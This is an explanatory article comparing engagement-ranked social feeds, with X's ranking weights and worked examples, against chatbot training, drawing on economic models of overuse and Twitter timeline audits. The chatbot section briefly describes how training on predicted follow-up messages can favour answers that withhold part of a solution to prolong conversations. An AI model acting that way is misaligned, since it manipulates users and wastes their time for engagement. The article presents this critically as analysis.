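# Engagement-optimised recommenders and understanding-oriented chatbots: where their incentives conflict

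## What does a recommender maximise, and what does a conversational assistant?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a person from far more than anyone could look at. It chooses the posts in a social media feed, the next video, or the products on a shop's front page. A conversational assistant, or chatbot, answers questions and requests in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue text plausibly. People find things out through both, and a company has to choose a numerical measure of a good result before it can train either system to produce one.

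That number often comes from engagement, the measured use of a product, such as clicks, replies, watch time, messages sent and return visits. Engagement optimisation means choosing content, answers or model versions because the company predicts, or has found, that they raise engagement. A company could also aim for understanding, which is what a person can later recall, explain or apply without the system's help. Someone who reads a clear account of compound interest and nods along may or may not have understood it. An unaided test, taken without the assistant or the feed, would show whether they had.

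### How a feed ranks posts

X (Twitter until July 2023) is a convenient case because it publishes much of its ranking code. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, examined the first release in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) and found that Twitter used the same kind of engagement-prediction algorithm as most major platforms. Twitter also published the formula that combines the predictions, which no major platform had done before.

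Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe how the 2023 system worked. When a user opened the "For You" timeline, the system gathered roughly 1,500 candidate posts, about half of them from accounts the user followed. A simple statistical model thinned the pool. A larger neural network then estimated, for every remaining post, the probability that this particular user would like it, reply to it, retweet it, and so on through a list of ten actions. Twitter's engineers, in a passage that Hootsuite's *Twitter reveals how its recommendation algorithm works* (2023) reproduces, described this network as "continuously trained on Tweet interactions to optimize for positive engagement". The last step was arithmetic. The system multiplied each probability by a weight, added up the results, and sorted the posts by the total:

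$$S = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Li and Gao point out that these are different kinds of quantity. The probabilities are forecasts, which later behaviour can prove right or wrong. The weights are the company's judgment of how much each reaction should count, and the company can change them whenever it likes.

Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* (2023) listed all ten weights. A like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1.0 and a reply 13.5. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75. Negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested", had a weight of −74, and a report to the moderators −369.

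Suppose the system has two posts to rank for one user. The first explains how central banks set interest rates, and the network gives it a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply. The second is a taunt aimed at supporters of a rival political party, with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. Leaving the other eight actions at zero, the scores are:

- explainer: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 13.5 = 0.05 + 0.0675 = 0.1175
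- taunt: 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 13.5 = 0.02 + 0.405 = 0.425

The taunt ranks first, with a score 3.6 times as high, although the user is two and a half times as likely to like the explainer. The negative weights can reverse this order. If the network also predicted a 0.42% chance that the user would tap "not interested" on the taunt, the taunt would lose its whole lead. But a user who enjoys the quarrel will not tap, so the correction works only when the taunt is annoying enough. None of the ten terms measures whether anyone learned how interest rates work.

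The numbers in the example are invented, and they do not show that a heavy weight on replies favours bad posts in general. In the 2024 election posts that Li and Gao studied, replies made up 46.4% of the engagement with posts linking to credible sources, against 33.0% for posts linking to low-credibility ones. They class a reply as a slow, effortful action and a like as a fast one. They object to the formula adding all reactions together, which lets any reaction substitute for any other at a fixed rate, so a post that nobody would bother to answer can still rise in the ranking on likes alone.

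The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions, so the ratio of 13.5 to 0.5 does not mean that Twitter valued one reply as much as 27 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of a later version of the code, adds that the weights also compensate for rarity, since people reply much less often than they like and the reply prediction would hardly change the score without a large weight.

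### Why a company would rank this way

A platform cannot observe whether a post was worth a reader's time, so it uses a proxy, something it can measure instead. The justification for this proxy is revealed preference, what people's behaviour suggests they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe engagement-based ranking in these terms, since the algorithm treats a reply or a click as a sign that the user wanted to see the post. They contrast this with stated preference, what people say they want when asked. To collect stated preferences, they showed Twitter users individual tweets and asked whether they wanted to see more like them.

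The two kinds of preference can agree. Twitter reported in *Ranking Tweets with TensorFlow*, a 2019 post on the blog of Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow, that putting the best tweets first increased satisfaction in user surveys as well as conversations and return visits. Twitter was describing its own product, but the claim is plausible because people mostly click on things that interest them. They also click on things they wish they hadn't, and a formula built only from clicks can't distinguish those cases.

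Some platforms now let users state their preferences directly. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) announced that Facebook users can type what they want to see more or less of, and that their recommendations change within the same session. These requests supplement the existing signals, which Meta lists as the posts people like, comment on and watch, "among thousands of other signals".

### What X's later releases changed

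X's next large release, in 2025, added Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, to moderation, post labelling and ranking. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced that code backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 places where it depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not published. An outsider could see what the code did, but often could not tell what values it ran with.

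X published a rebuilt system in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. In the notes that accompany the code, X (2026) states that it has removed every hand-engineered feature. A network derived from Grok now learns what is relevant from the user's own history of likes, replies and shares. The notes list fifteen predicted actions, including dwelling on a post and following or muting its author. As its last step, the system still computes a weighted sum of these predictions.

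The weights followed in August. According to Li and Gao, the reply weight had fallen from 13.5 to 5.0. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the like weight was unchanged and counts about sixty predictions. One is the number of seconds a user will spend on a post, weighted at 0.004 per second. Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* (2026) that X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules.

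The table below shows the two example posts' scores under these weights. For the last column, we assume the user would spend a minute on the explainer and ten seconds on the taunt.

| Post | 2023 weights | August 2026 weights, likes and replies only | The same, with viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | 0.1175 | 0.075 | 0.315 |
| Taunt | 0.425 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Cutting the reply weight narrows the gap, but the taunt stays ahead at any reply weight above 1.2. Adding viewing time puts the explainer first. These calculations use the raw weights, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns that the contribution in the live system also depends on how the model scales its predictions. Still, they show how much the ranking depends on which behaviours a company counts.

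In principle, though, viewing time is no closer to understanding. In October 2026 Musk announced a model that better predicts how long people will look at a post, and another that searches for posts people read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* (2026) noted that a detailed explanation could benefit, but that an outrageous claim or a deliberately suspenseful story might hold attention just as well. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) pointed out that X had not disclosed how much the new models would count.

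Proxies also become less reliable as the people who write posts learn what the formula rewards. Mick, a practitioner who follows each release, reported in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (2026) that X had begun labelling posts that fish for replies and that, by X's own description, predicted replies no longer count for those posts. Mick could not confirm that the rule was live, because the setting that finally turns it on is not in the public code. If the rule is live, X has concluded that some replies are not the kind of conversation it meant to reward.

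### How a developer makes a chatbot

A chatbot produces its answer a piece at a time rather than sorting a pool of posts. Its developer shapes those answers in several stages.

The first is pretraining. The model reads an enormous quantity of text and learns to predict each next fragment from what came before. This gives it a broad command of language and facts but no particular wish to be of use, and so the developer usually goes on to train it on example conversations that show what a good answer looks like. Next come comparisons. A human rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, many thousands of times over. From these choices the developer trains a reward model, a second model whose job is to score answers. In the usual form, the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two answers have to predict the rater's choice:

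$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, a rater would be equally likely to prefer either one. If answer A leads by one point, a rater would prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%.

The next step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. For mathematics or programming, an automatic check of the result can replace the rater. Before release, the company may run an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two product versions on live users.

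The closest equivalent to X's weighted sum is the reward model's score. In the basic recipe, that score represents approval, meaning a rater's stated preference about a single answer just after reading it. Approval differs from engagement because a rater can approve of an answer that ends the conversation. It is also not a measure of understanding, since the rater need not learn anything and nobody checks later whether they did. Engagement can still enter the process at several points.

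| Stage | What the developer optimises or compares | How engagement or approval can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Prediction of the next fragment of text | Through the choice of text, for instance forum posts with many upvotes |
| Example conversations | Likeness to the examples | Through a preference for real conversations that users rated highly or that ran long |
| Comparisons | Which answer someone prefers | Through raters' approval, or users' thumbs up and down |
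| Reward model | Agreement with the recorded choices | Through further targets, such as whether the user will write again |
| Reinforcement learning | The reward model's score | Through whatever the reward model has already absorbed |
| A/B test | Behaviour of live users | Through messages sent, time spent or retention, the share of users who come back after a given time |

The fourth row affects the answers most. If the reward model predicts whether the user will send another message, an answer that settles the question can score lower than one that answers half of it and offers to continue. A developer can train for this deliberately, as Meta has with some of its social chatbots, or produce the same effect unintentionally by training for approval and then releasing whichever version brings more people back.

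### Why engagement is easier to measure than understanding

When a user likes a post, the company records within seconds who liked it, which post it was and which version of the software was running. Likes cost nothing to collect, and millions arrive each day. Retention takes longer to measure, but still only days or weeks.

Whether someone has understood something becomes clear later, and usually outside the product, such as in an exam, at work or in an argument with a friend. To measure understanding, the company would have to wait, test willing users on questions with known answers, and separate the effect of its product from that of everything else they read in the meantime. Companies outside education seldom have a commercial reason to do this, so understanding mostly goes unmeasured, and training can use only the signals already available.

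Those signals can be hard to interpret. A user who sends twelve messages may be a student working through a proof, or someone who cannot get a clear answer. A user who leaves after one reply may have given up or found what they needed.

The two goals also conflict over friction, meaning any effort, delay or obstacle between a person and the next item or answer. A slow page is friction, and so is a tutor's request that the student attempt a problem before seeing the solution. A company that optimises for engagement has a reason to remove both, because some people leave at every obstacle. For the learner, only the slow page is clearly a waste. The tutor's request may reduce the number of messages the student sends this evening and still raise their mark on an unaided test next month. More use goes with more learning up to a point, since nobody learns from a product they never open. Economists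 use models of overuse to try to locate that point.

A feed can be built for something other than engagement, and a chatbot can be built for engagement. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, present MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that lets users inspect and change the ranking. The technologies are also converging. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that Meta is merging language models with the recommendation systems behind Facebook and Instagram. A chatbot trained to prolong conversations is optimised for engagement, whatever it talks about. A recommender, meanwhile, could still rank posts by a weighted sum of probabilities but include the probability that the reader will correctly answer a question about the post a week later. The arithmetic would be no harder, but to train that prediction the company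 would need a large number of readers' answers to such questions, which scrolling does not produce.

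## Why can more engagement leave a user worse off?

A company may rank by engagement because it sincerely wants to please its users and assumes that people stay longer when they are enjoying themselves. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show where this reasoning fails. The platform in the model wants to make its users as well off as it can, but it can only observe what they do.

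They start with the example of a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them, and the host takes this as a sign of enjoyment and refills the bowl. But the host can't tell from the nearly empty bowl whether the guest was delighted or was hoping that someone would move it out of reach.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the user as two decision-makers. The impulsive self, which they label system 1, reacts only to the item on the screen. The reflective self, system 2, thinks ahead, and its preferences count as the user's real ones. The user sees a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and four quantities determine what happens:

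- $v$, the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested
- $W$, the outside option, or what the time spent on one item would be worth elsewhere
- $q$, the span, the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more
- $p$, the "moreishness", the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without making a decision.

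A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. It stays interested after each item with probability $q$, so it wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average, or ten if $q$ is 0.9. Each item brings $v$ and uses up time worth $W$, so the expected gain from this phase is $(v-W)/(1-q)$.

In the second phase the reflective self has had enough, but it can't leave until the impulsive self lets go. That takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, which is none if $p$ is zero and one if $p$ is a half. The extra items are worth nothing to the reflective self and still cost $W$ each. Adding the two phases gives the user's expected utility $S$ and the expected session length $T$:

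$$E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it knows how sessions tend to go. If the first formula gives a negative number, the user doesn't open the app, so utility and session length are both zero.

Moreishness lengthens the session and lowers the utility. The table shows how much, for $v=2$, $W=1$ and $q=0.9$.

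| Moreishness $p$ | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

If $p$ rises any further, the user quits and session length drops from 20 to zero. Engagement therefore peaks when the platform is worth nothing to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when moreishness is the only thing that varies. If a platform made its content steadily more moreish, session length would rise with every change until users went "cold turkey".

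### Why session length is ambiguous

Suppose the platform had instead found content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer, with $q$ at 0.95 and $p$ at zero. Average session length would again rise from 10 to 20, but utility would also be 20. An A/B test comparing average session lengths would score the two changes equally, although this one doubled the user's benefit and the earlier one eliminated it.

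In the first of the paper's three examples, content differs only in quality and none of it draws in the impulsive self, so engagement is a good guide to utility, which is why optimising for it seems so reasonable. The table above follows the second example, in which only moreishness varies. In the third, quality and moreishness rise together, since things that are hard to put down are often enjoyable too. Let the value of an item be $2+p$, with $W$ and $q$ as in the table. As $p$ rises from zero to about 0.68, sessions lengthen from 10 items to about 12, and utility rises from 10 to 14.7. After that, sessions keep getting longer while utility falls, reaching zero when sessions are nearly 30 items long. A company that stopped early would leave its users better off, but session data don't show where to stop.

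Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that is best for the user, then it is either more moreish, or it has a longer span and a lower value per item. The second case can happen without any impulsiveness, as when a platform offers a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. With $p$ at zero, ten items worth 2 each give the user a utility of 10, while twenty items worth 1.4 each give a utility of 8 and a session twice as long. The user deliberately chooses each of the twenty items because it is better than the outside option, but still ends up worse off than with the ten.

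Maximising engagement does users little harm when a platform's content is never very moreish and all of roughly the same value. If $p$ never exceeds 0.05, item values stay within 0.05 of 2, and the best possible session has ten items, then by the paper's formula the user loses at most about 1.1 units of utility. How well engagement works as a proxy therefore depends on the platform's content. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the two cases to salad and junk food.

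A platform can try to find out whether users stay because they are interested or because they are hooked. It could suggest a break in the feed. People who are still interested will carry on, while people who were only hooked get a chance to leave, so many departures after a break suggest moreish content. The platform could also ask users how they felt about their session, as many platforms do, though surveys yield far less data than clicks.

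### Do people use more than they want to?

All this assumes that what people want on reflection differs enough from what they do to matter. To test that, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital Addiction*, 2021) ran an experiment in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

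The researchers gave a randomly chosen group a feature for setting daily limits on each app. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases users could not override a limit once they had reached it. Although nobody was paid to do so, 78% of the group set limits that constrained them and kept using them through the final weeks. The group's use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the feature. People who wanted all the time they spent scrolling would have no reason to pay to limit it, so this is better evidence of unwanted use than a complaint in a survey.

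A second, independently randomised treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. The lasting drop is a sign of habit, meaning that use today raises the desire to use tomorrow. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit out of their model.

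Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, amplified by habit, accounted for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. The 48 minutes is a long-run projection that depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how quickly habits fade, whereas the 22 minutes was measured. The participants had also volunteered, and the surveys helped them set limits that matched their own ideal, which probably made the limits more effective than the feature alone would have been.

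If 31% of the items in the earlier example were unwanted, the session would have about 14.5 items instead of 10, and utility would be 5.5 instead of 10. This translation is rough because the two models define overuse differently, but it would place the average user well short of the point where the platform is worthless. Users varied widely, however. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reported that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

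The measured harm was mild. Paying people to cut back raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, and the changes in happiness, depression and anxiety were not statistically significant. Allcott and colleagues estimated the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks. They also stress that people can use a product more than they would like and still benefit a good deal from it, as in the middle rows of the table.

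### Staying because everyone else does

Even a user with perfect self-control might be worse off because a platform exists. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The questions involved real money, which gave students a reason to answer honestly. The researchers asked each student about three situations, and the table gives current users' average answers.

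| What happens for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| The student deactivates and everyone else carries on | would need to receive $55 | would need to receive $47 |
| The student deactivates, after the other participants at the university have been asked to do so for money | would need to receive $39 | would need to receive $37 |
| All participants at the university deactivate, including the student | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

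The first row shows the usual measure of what a free product is worth to people, and by that measure both platforms look valuable. In the last row, their value is negative. Bursztyn and colleagues call this combination a product market trap, in which each student is better off using the platform as long as others do, but many would prefer that nobody used it. They repeated the exercise with map apps, which people don't use to keep up with their friends, and found that students wanted those to exist.

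In a later brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) reported why users stayed on a platform they wished would go away. The most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users.

The estimated number of trapped users depends on the question. In the money measure, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform's existence, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok when asked directly. For Instagram, the direct question gave the higher figure, 57% compared with 46%. The campus-wide deactivation was also partly hypothetical, because it would go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up. In the Instagram study, students put the chance of that at about 45%. The reversal of sign is striking, but college students are unusually heavy users with unusually dense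 social circles, so the exact dollar amounts may not carry over to other people.

Neither group of researchers combines the two models, but the outside option $W$ connects them. If a student's friends all move their plans onto Instagram, an evening away from Instagram is worth less. Suppose $W$ falls from 1 to 0.8 for the user in the last row of the first table. Utility, measured against that poorer alternative, rises from 0 to 4, and the user who was about to quit stays, even though the content is no better. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that this gives companies a reason to make going without their product more unpleasant. They mention the green bubbles that mark texts from people who don't own an iPhone.

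### When people work to the measure

So far, the platform has only chosen from a fixed set of items. But the employees who build a product and the people who post on it also respond to what the company rewards. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people treat it as a target. The posts on X written to attract replies are an example.

One reason is that rewarding one task can draw effort away from others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several tasks, some of which their employer can measure better than others. If only the measured task earns a bonus, workers give up bonus pay for every hour they spend on the unmeasured one. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time on test practice and less on what the test leaves out, without being lazy or dishonest. This is why,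 in their analysis, an employer may sensibly pay a fixed wage even when it has good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

The same logic could apply inside a company that runs a feed or a chatbot. A team might have to choose between spending the month on notifications that bring people back and checking whether the product's explanations are correct. If promotions depend on weekly visits, the team will work on the notifications. To change that, the company would have to find a way to measure whether the explanations are correct, or put less weight on visits. Counting visits more precisely would not help, since the company already counts them accurately.

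Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, modelled the people who make the posts. Each creator chooses how much to invest in quality, which is expensive and which readers like, and how far to use tricks such as sensational headlines, which are cheap and which readers dislike. Both raise engagement. The platform shows the reader whichever item would get the most engagement, leaving out any that the reader would find worse than nothing. In a simple version with identical readers,

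$$\text{engagement} = \text{quality} + \text{tricks} \qquad\qquad \text{utility} = 1 + \text{quality} - \text{tricks}$$

where 1 is the benefit of a plain item with neither. A creator who invests nothing in quality can add one unit of tricks before readers refuse the item, and gets an engagement score of 1. A rival who tries to win with tricks alone will drive readers away. But a rival who adds half a unit of quality can afford one and a half units of tricks, for a score of 2. The rival's post is better made, it has more clickbait, and the reader's utility is still zero.

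The paper's first result is that, when readers are identical and tricks take creators some effort, posts with more tricks also have at least as much quality. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in survey data on tweets that Milli and colleagues had collected. Tweets from people who seemed angrier did have more likes, but the correlation was weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. The test also used likes as its measure of quality, and likes are themselves a form of engagement, so it offers only thin support for the theory.

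In the model, if readers are identical and tricks take creators no effort, readers consume content of the same average quality under engagement ranking as they would if the platform ranked by quality directly. Every creator uses as many tricks as readers will tolerate, so creators can compete only on quality. When tricks take effort, creators spend part of their effort on them and quality falls. Immorlica and colleagues infer that publishing the ranking formula, as Twitter did in 2023, could improve what people see, because creators would spend less effort working out how to game it.

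Identical readers are a strong assumption. When readers differ widely in how much clickbait they tolerate, each creator aims at one group and has less reason to invest in quality. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case with $N$ such groups and free tricks in which average quality is at most $1/N$, against 2/3 if the platform ranked by quality. Higher quality also need not make readers better off, because the tricks can cancel out the gain. With identical readers and free tricks, engagement ranking gives readers zero utility. If the platform instead picked at random from the acceptable items, creators would have no reason to invest in quality or tricks, and readers would get plain items with a utility of 1. Engagement ranking can still do better than random selection when there are two groups of readers with fairly similar tolerance for clickbait.

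Ranking by engagement might also be a problem for a company that cares only about engagement. Immorlica and colleagues show that when readers vary enough, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement, because ranking by quality changes what creators make. In practice, the platform would have to estimate quality from occasional feedback.

### Does retention correct the error?

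Companies track retention as well as session length, but the threat of users leaving only gives them a reason to keep users' utility from falling below zero. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user quits as soon as expected utility becomes negative. The user in the first table comes back whether their utility is 10 or 1, so a company that made sessions as long as possible without losing this user would end up in the last row. This undermines a common defence of engagement optimisation, which is that companies have to serve users well to keep them because users who are worse off will eventually leave.

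Retention becomes more informative when users differ. A second user whose time is worth 1.2 per item rather than 1, but who is otherwise the same, quits when $p$ reaches about 0.87. At that point, the first user still gains more than 3 units from each session. So if a change lengthens sessions but reduces the number of people who visit, it has probably made the content more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend tracking the number of users and how often they visit for this reason. This is only a partial answer, because the users who leave are the ones with the best alternatives. The company learns much less about those who stay, some of whom may have little else to do.

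The floor at zero holds only if users predict their own behaviour correctly, and in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues people underestimated their future use by about 4%. In the running example, someone who expects a session of 19.6 items but ends up with 20.4 expects to gain 0.4 and instead loses 0.4, so they keep returning to something slightly bad for them. An error of that size does little harm. The collective trap is a bigger problem for the defence, because a platform where people stay for their friends can have excellent retention even if many of its users would pay to abolish it.

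People can want to stay on a platform even when leaving would improve their well-being. The World Happiness Report (2026) describes a large study in which users would have demanded significant payment to give up Facebook, but those assigned to go without it for a month ended up happier and less anxious.

### From scrolling to learning

Kleinberg and colleagues wrote about streams of posts and videos, so applying their model to a chatbot's answers and to learning is an inference from their work, though the quantities carry over fairly naturally. An item becomes one exchange with the assistant, and the span becomes the number of exchanges in which the person still has something to find out. Moreishness becomes the chance that, after that point, a teasing last line draws another message from them.

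Suppose a student wants to know why a bond's price falls when interest rates rise. One assistant gives a full explanation with a worked example, and the student is done in two exchanges. Another gives a correct but partial answer each time and offers to continue, so the same explanation takes six exchanges. This is the same pattern as the long series of instructional videos, with more items and less value in each. A third assistant explains everything in two exchanges and then tempts the student into four more about famous market crashes, which is moreishness. A fourth also takes six exchanges, because it asks the student to work out the bond's price before it shows the answer. Measured by number of messages, the last three assistants score the same, and all score higher than the first.

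The analogy has limits. Utility in the model is whatever the reflective self values, and that may not be understanding.

The model's impulsive self can also only prolong a session, and the formulas above have no term for a user who leaves too early. Learners often give up as soon as an exercise gets hard, when on reflection they would rather have finished it. A change that keeps them working for another ten minutes could raise both engagement and understanding.

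## Do feeds ranked by engagement show people what they would choose on reflection?

The model in the previous section allows engagement and reflective preference to diverge, but only data from real platforms can show whether they do. Critics of engagement ranking usually make three claims together. They say that hostile or unreliable posts attract engagement, that ranking by engagement shows people more of these posts, and that people would reject the posts on reflection. Each claim needs its own evidence. A hostile post can collect replies in a feed with no ranking algorithm, and some people who see more political anger because of an algorithm may be glad to see it.

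### What attracts engagement

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts about the opposing political side drew engagement on Facebook and Twitter in the years before the 2020 US election. They describe the result as correlational and could not tell how much the platforms' algorithms contributed to it.

People who post inflammatory things may also have more followers, which could explain such correlations. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, avoided this problem by comparing posts by the same user. They collected 10,966,502 posts with links to news sites from seven platforms, mostly from January 2024. They rated the sites with scores that combine the judgments of fact-checkers, journalists and academics. A user's posts linking to the lowest-rated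 sites received about 7% more likes and reshares than the same user's posts linking to the highest-rated sites.

The pattern appeared on all seven platforms and was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. Engagement ranking therefore can't be the whole cause, and Mosleh and colleagues suggest that readers may be drawn to novel, negative or moralising material. X was the only platform where they could also count views. There, a user's low-quality links got more views, but low quality was only a fifth as strongly associated with views as with engagement, so extra likes did not bring a proportional increase in audience.

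Reliable news still received far more engagement in total, because people posted much more of it. The difference came more from weak engagement with well-known outlets such as the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal than from strong engagement with unreliable sites. The scores apply to whole sites, so a careful article on a poor site counts as low quality.

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) provides causal evidence from an experiment that changed what people saw. In 2022, 742 people, recruited mostly through Twitter advertisements, installed a browser extension. After two weeks of recording, the extension began to hide toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a randomly chosen half of them. A classifier estimated what share of human raters would call a text toxic, meaning roughly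 rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion, and the extension hid anything that scored above 0.3. It hid the text inside the browser, so the platforms received no signal that anything was missing.

The extension hid 7% of the content these users would have seen. Over the next six weeks, an index of their engagement, which included time spent, reactions and clicks, fell by 0.054 standard deviations relative to the control group. The effect was largest on Facebook, where they spent 1.3 minutes less per day, a drop of 9.2%. They also spent 1.8 minutes more per day on other sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. The toxicity of what they wrote also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

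Hiding any posts that an algorithm has picked for their appeal might reduce engagement, and the experiment had no comparison group with posts hidden at random. A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people helps address this problem because the researchers chose the posts. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing for it. The evidence that hostile posts attract engagement is therefore good, even if the effect on total use is small.

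### What Twitter's ranking added

Milli and colleagues compared two timelines for each person to measure the effect of ranking. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked timeline, covering the page so the person could not read them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed.

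Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it on Twitter. If they considered a tweet political, they also rated how partisan it was, said whether its author expressed animosity towards the other side, and reported how it made them feel about their own political side and the opposing one.

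The audit compares the ranked timeline with a chronological one because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows twenty furious commentators will see furious tweets under any ranking, and a researcher who studied only the ranked timeline would attribute them to the algorithm instead of that person's choice. Both timelines in the audit belong to the same person, who follows the same accounts in both, so the difference between them comes from the algorithm, which reorders tweets and adds some from accounts the person doesn't follow.

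Even a large difference in anger would not prove that users disliked the result. They might prefer the angriest tweets from the accounts they follow but have no way to select them. Asking users about each tweet addresses this possibility, because following an account does not show which of its tweets they prefer.

The table gives the main differences between the engagement-ranked and chronological timelines. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings of chronological tweets vary.

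| What participants rated | Difference in the ranked timeline |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of the in-group | +0.08 |
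| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Of the political tweets in the ranked timeline, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological one. For out-group animosity, the figures were 46% and 38%. Hostility was already common in the chronological timeline, and ranking increased it moderately. Readers also felt more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, the four emotions in the survey, with the ranked timeline. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because they assumed that a company testing for retention would learn to avoid upsetting people.

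The audit covers ten tweets per timeline on one platform, before Twitter became X and rebuilt its ranking around Grok. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Because the audit is a snapshot, it could also understate the effect of ranking. If people have learned to write angrier tweets because those spread further, the chronological timeline is angrier too, and the comparison does not measure that increase.

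### Which accounts gained visibility

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data by account in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*. Most participants leaned left, so the researchers matched the 188 who leaned right with 188 similar people who leaned left. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier, appeared in the chronological timelines of 94 of these 376 people and in the ranked timelines of 179. News organisations mostly appeared in fewer people's ranked timelines than chronological ones, with the Associated Press dropping from 52 people to 12 and the New York Times from 56 to 23.

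Right-leaning accounts gained visibility among Democrats, Republicans and independents. But when Efstratiou and colleagues compared 2,667 accounts and adjusted for how each one behaved, being right-leaning no longer made a difference. Accounts gained more visibility if they posted agitating tweets or if Musk had replied to or retweeted them, and both were more common among right-leaning accounts. Left-leaning accounts still lost some visibility after these adjustments.

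Accounts that often linked to other websites also lost visibility. Efstratiou and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may have been maximising time on Twitter, which links reduce by sending people elsewhere. If so, that goal conflicts directly with helping people understand, because the explanation is often in the linked article.

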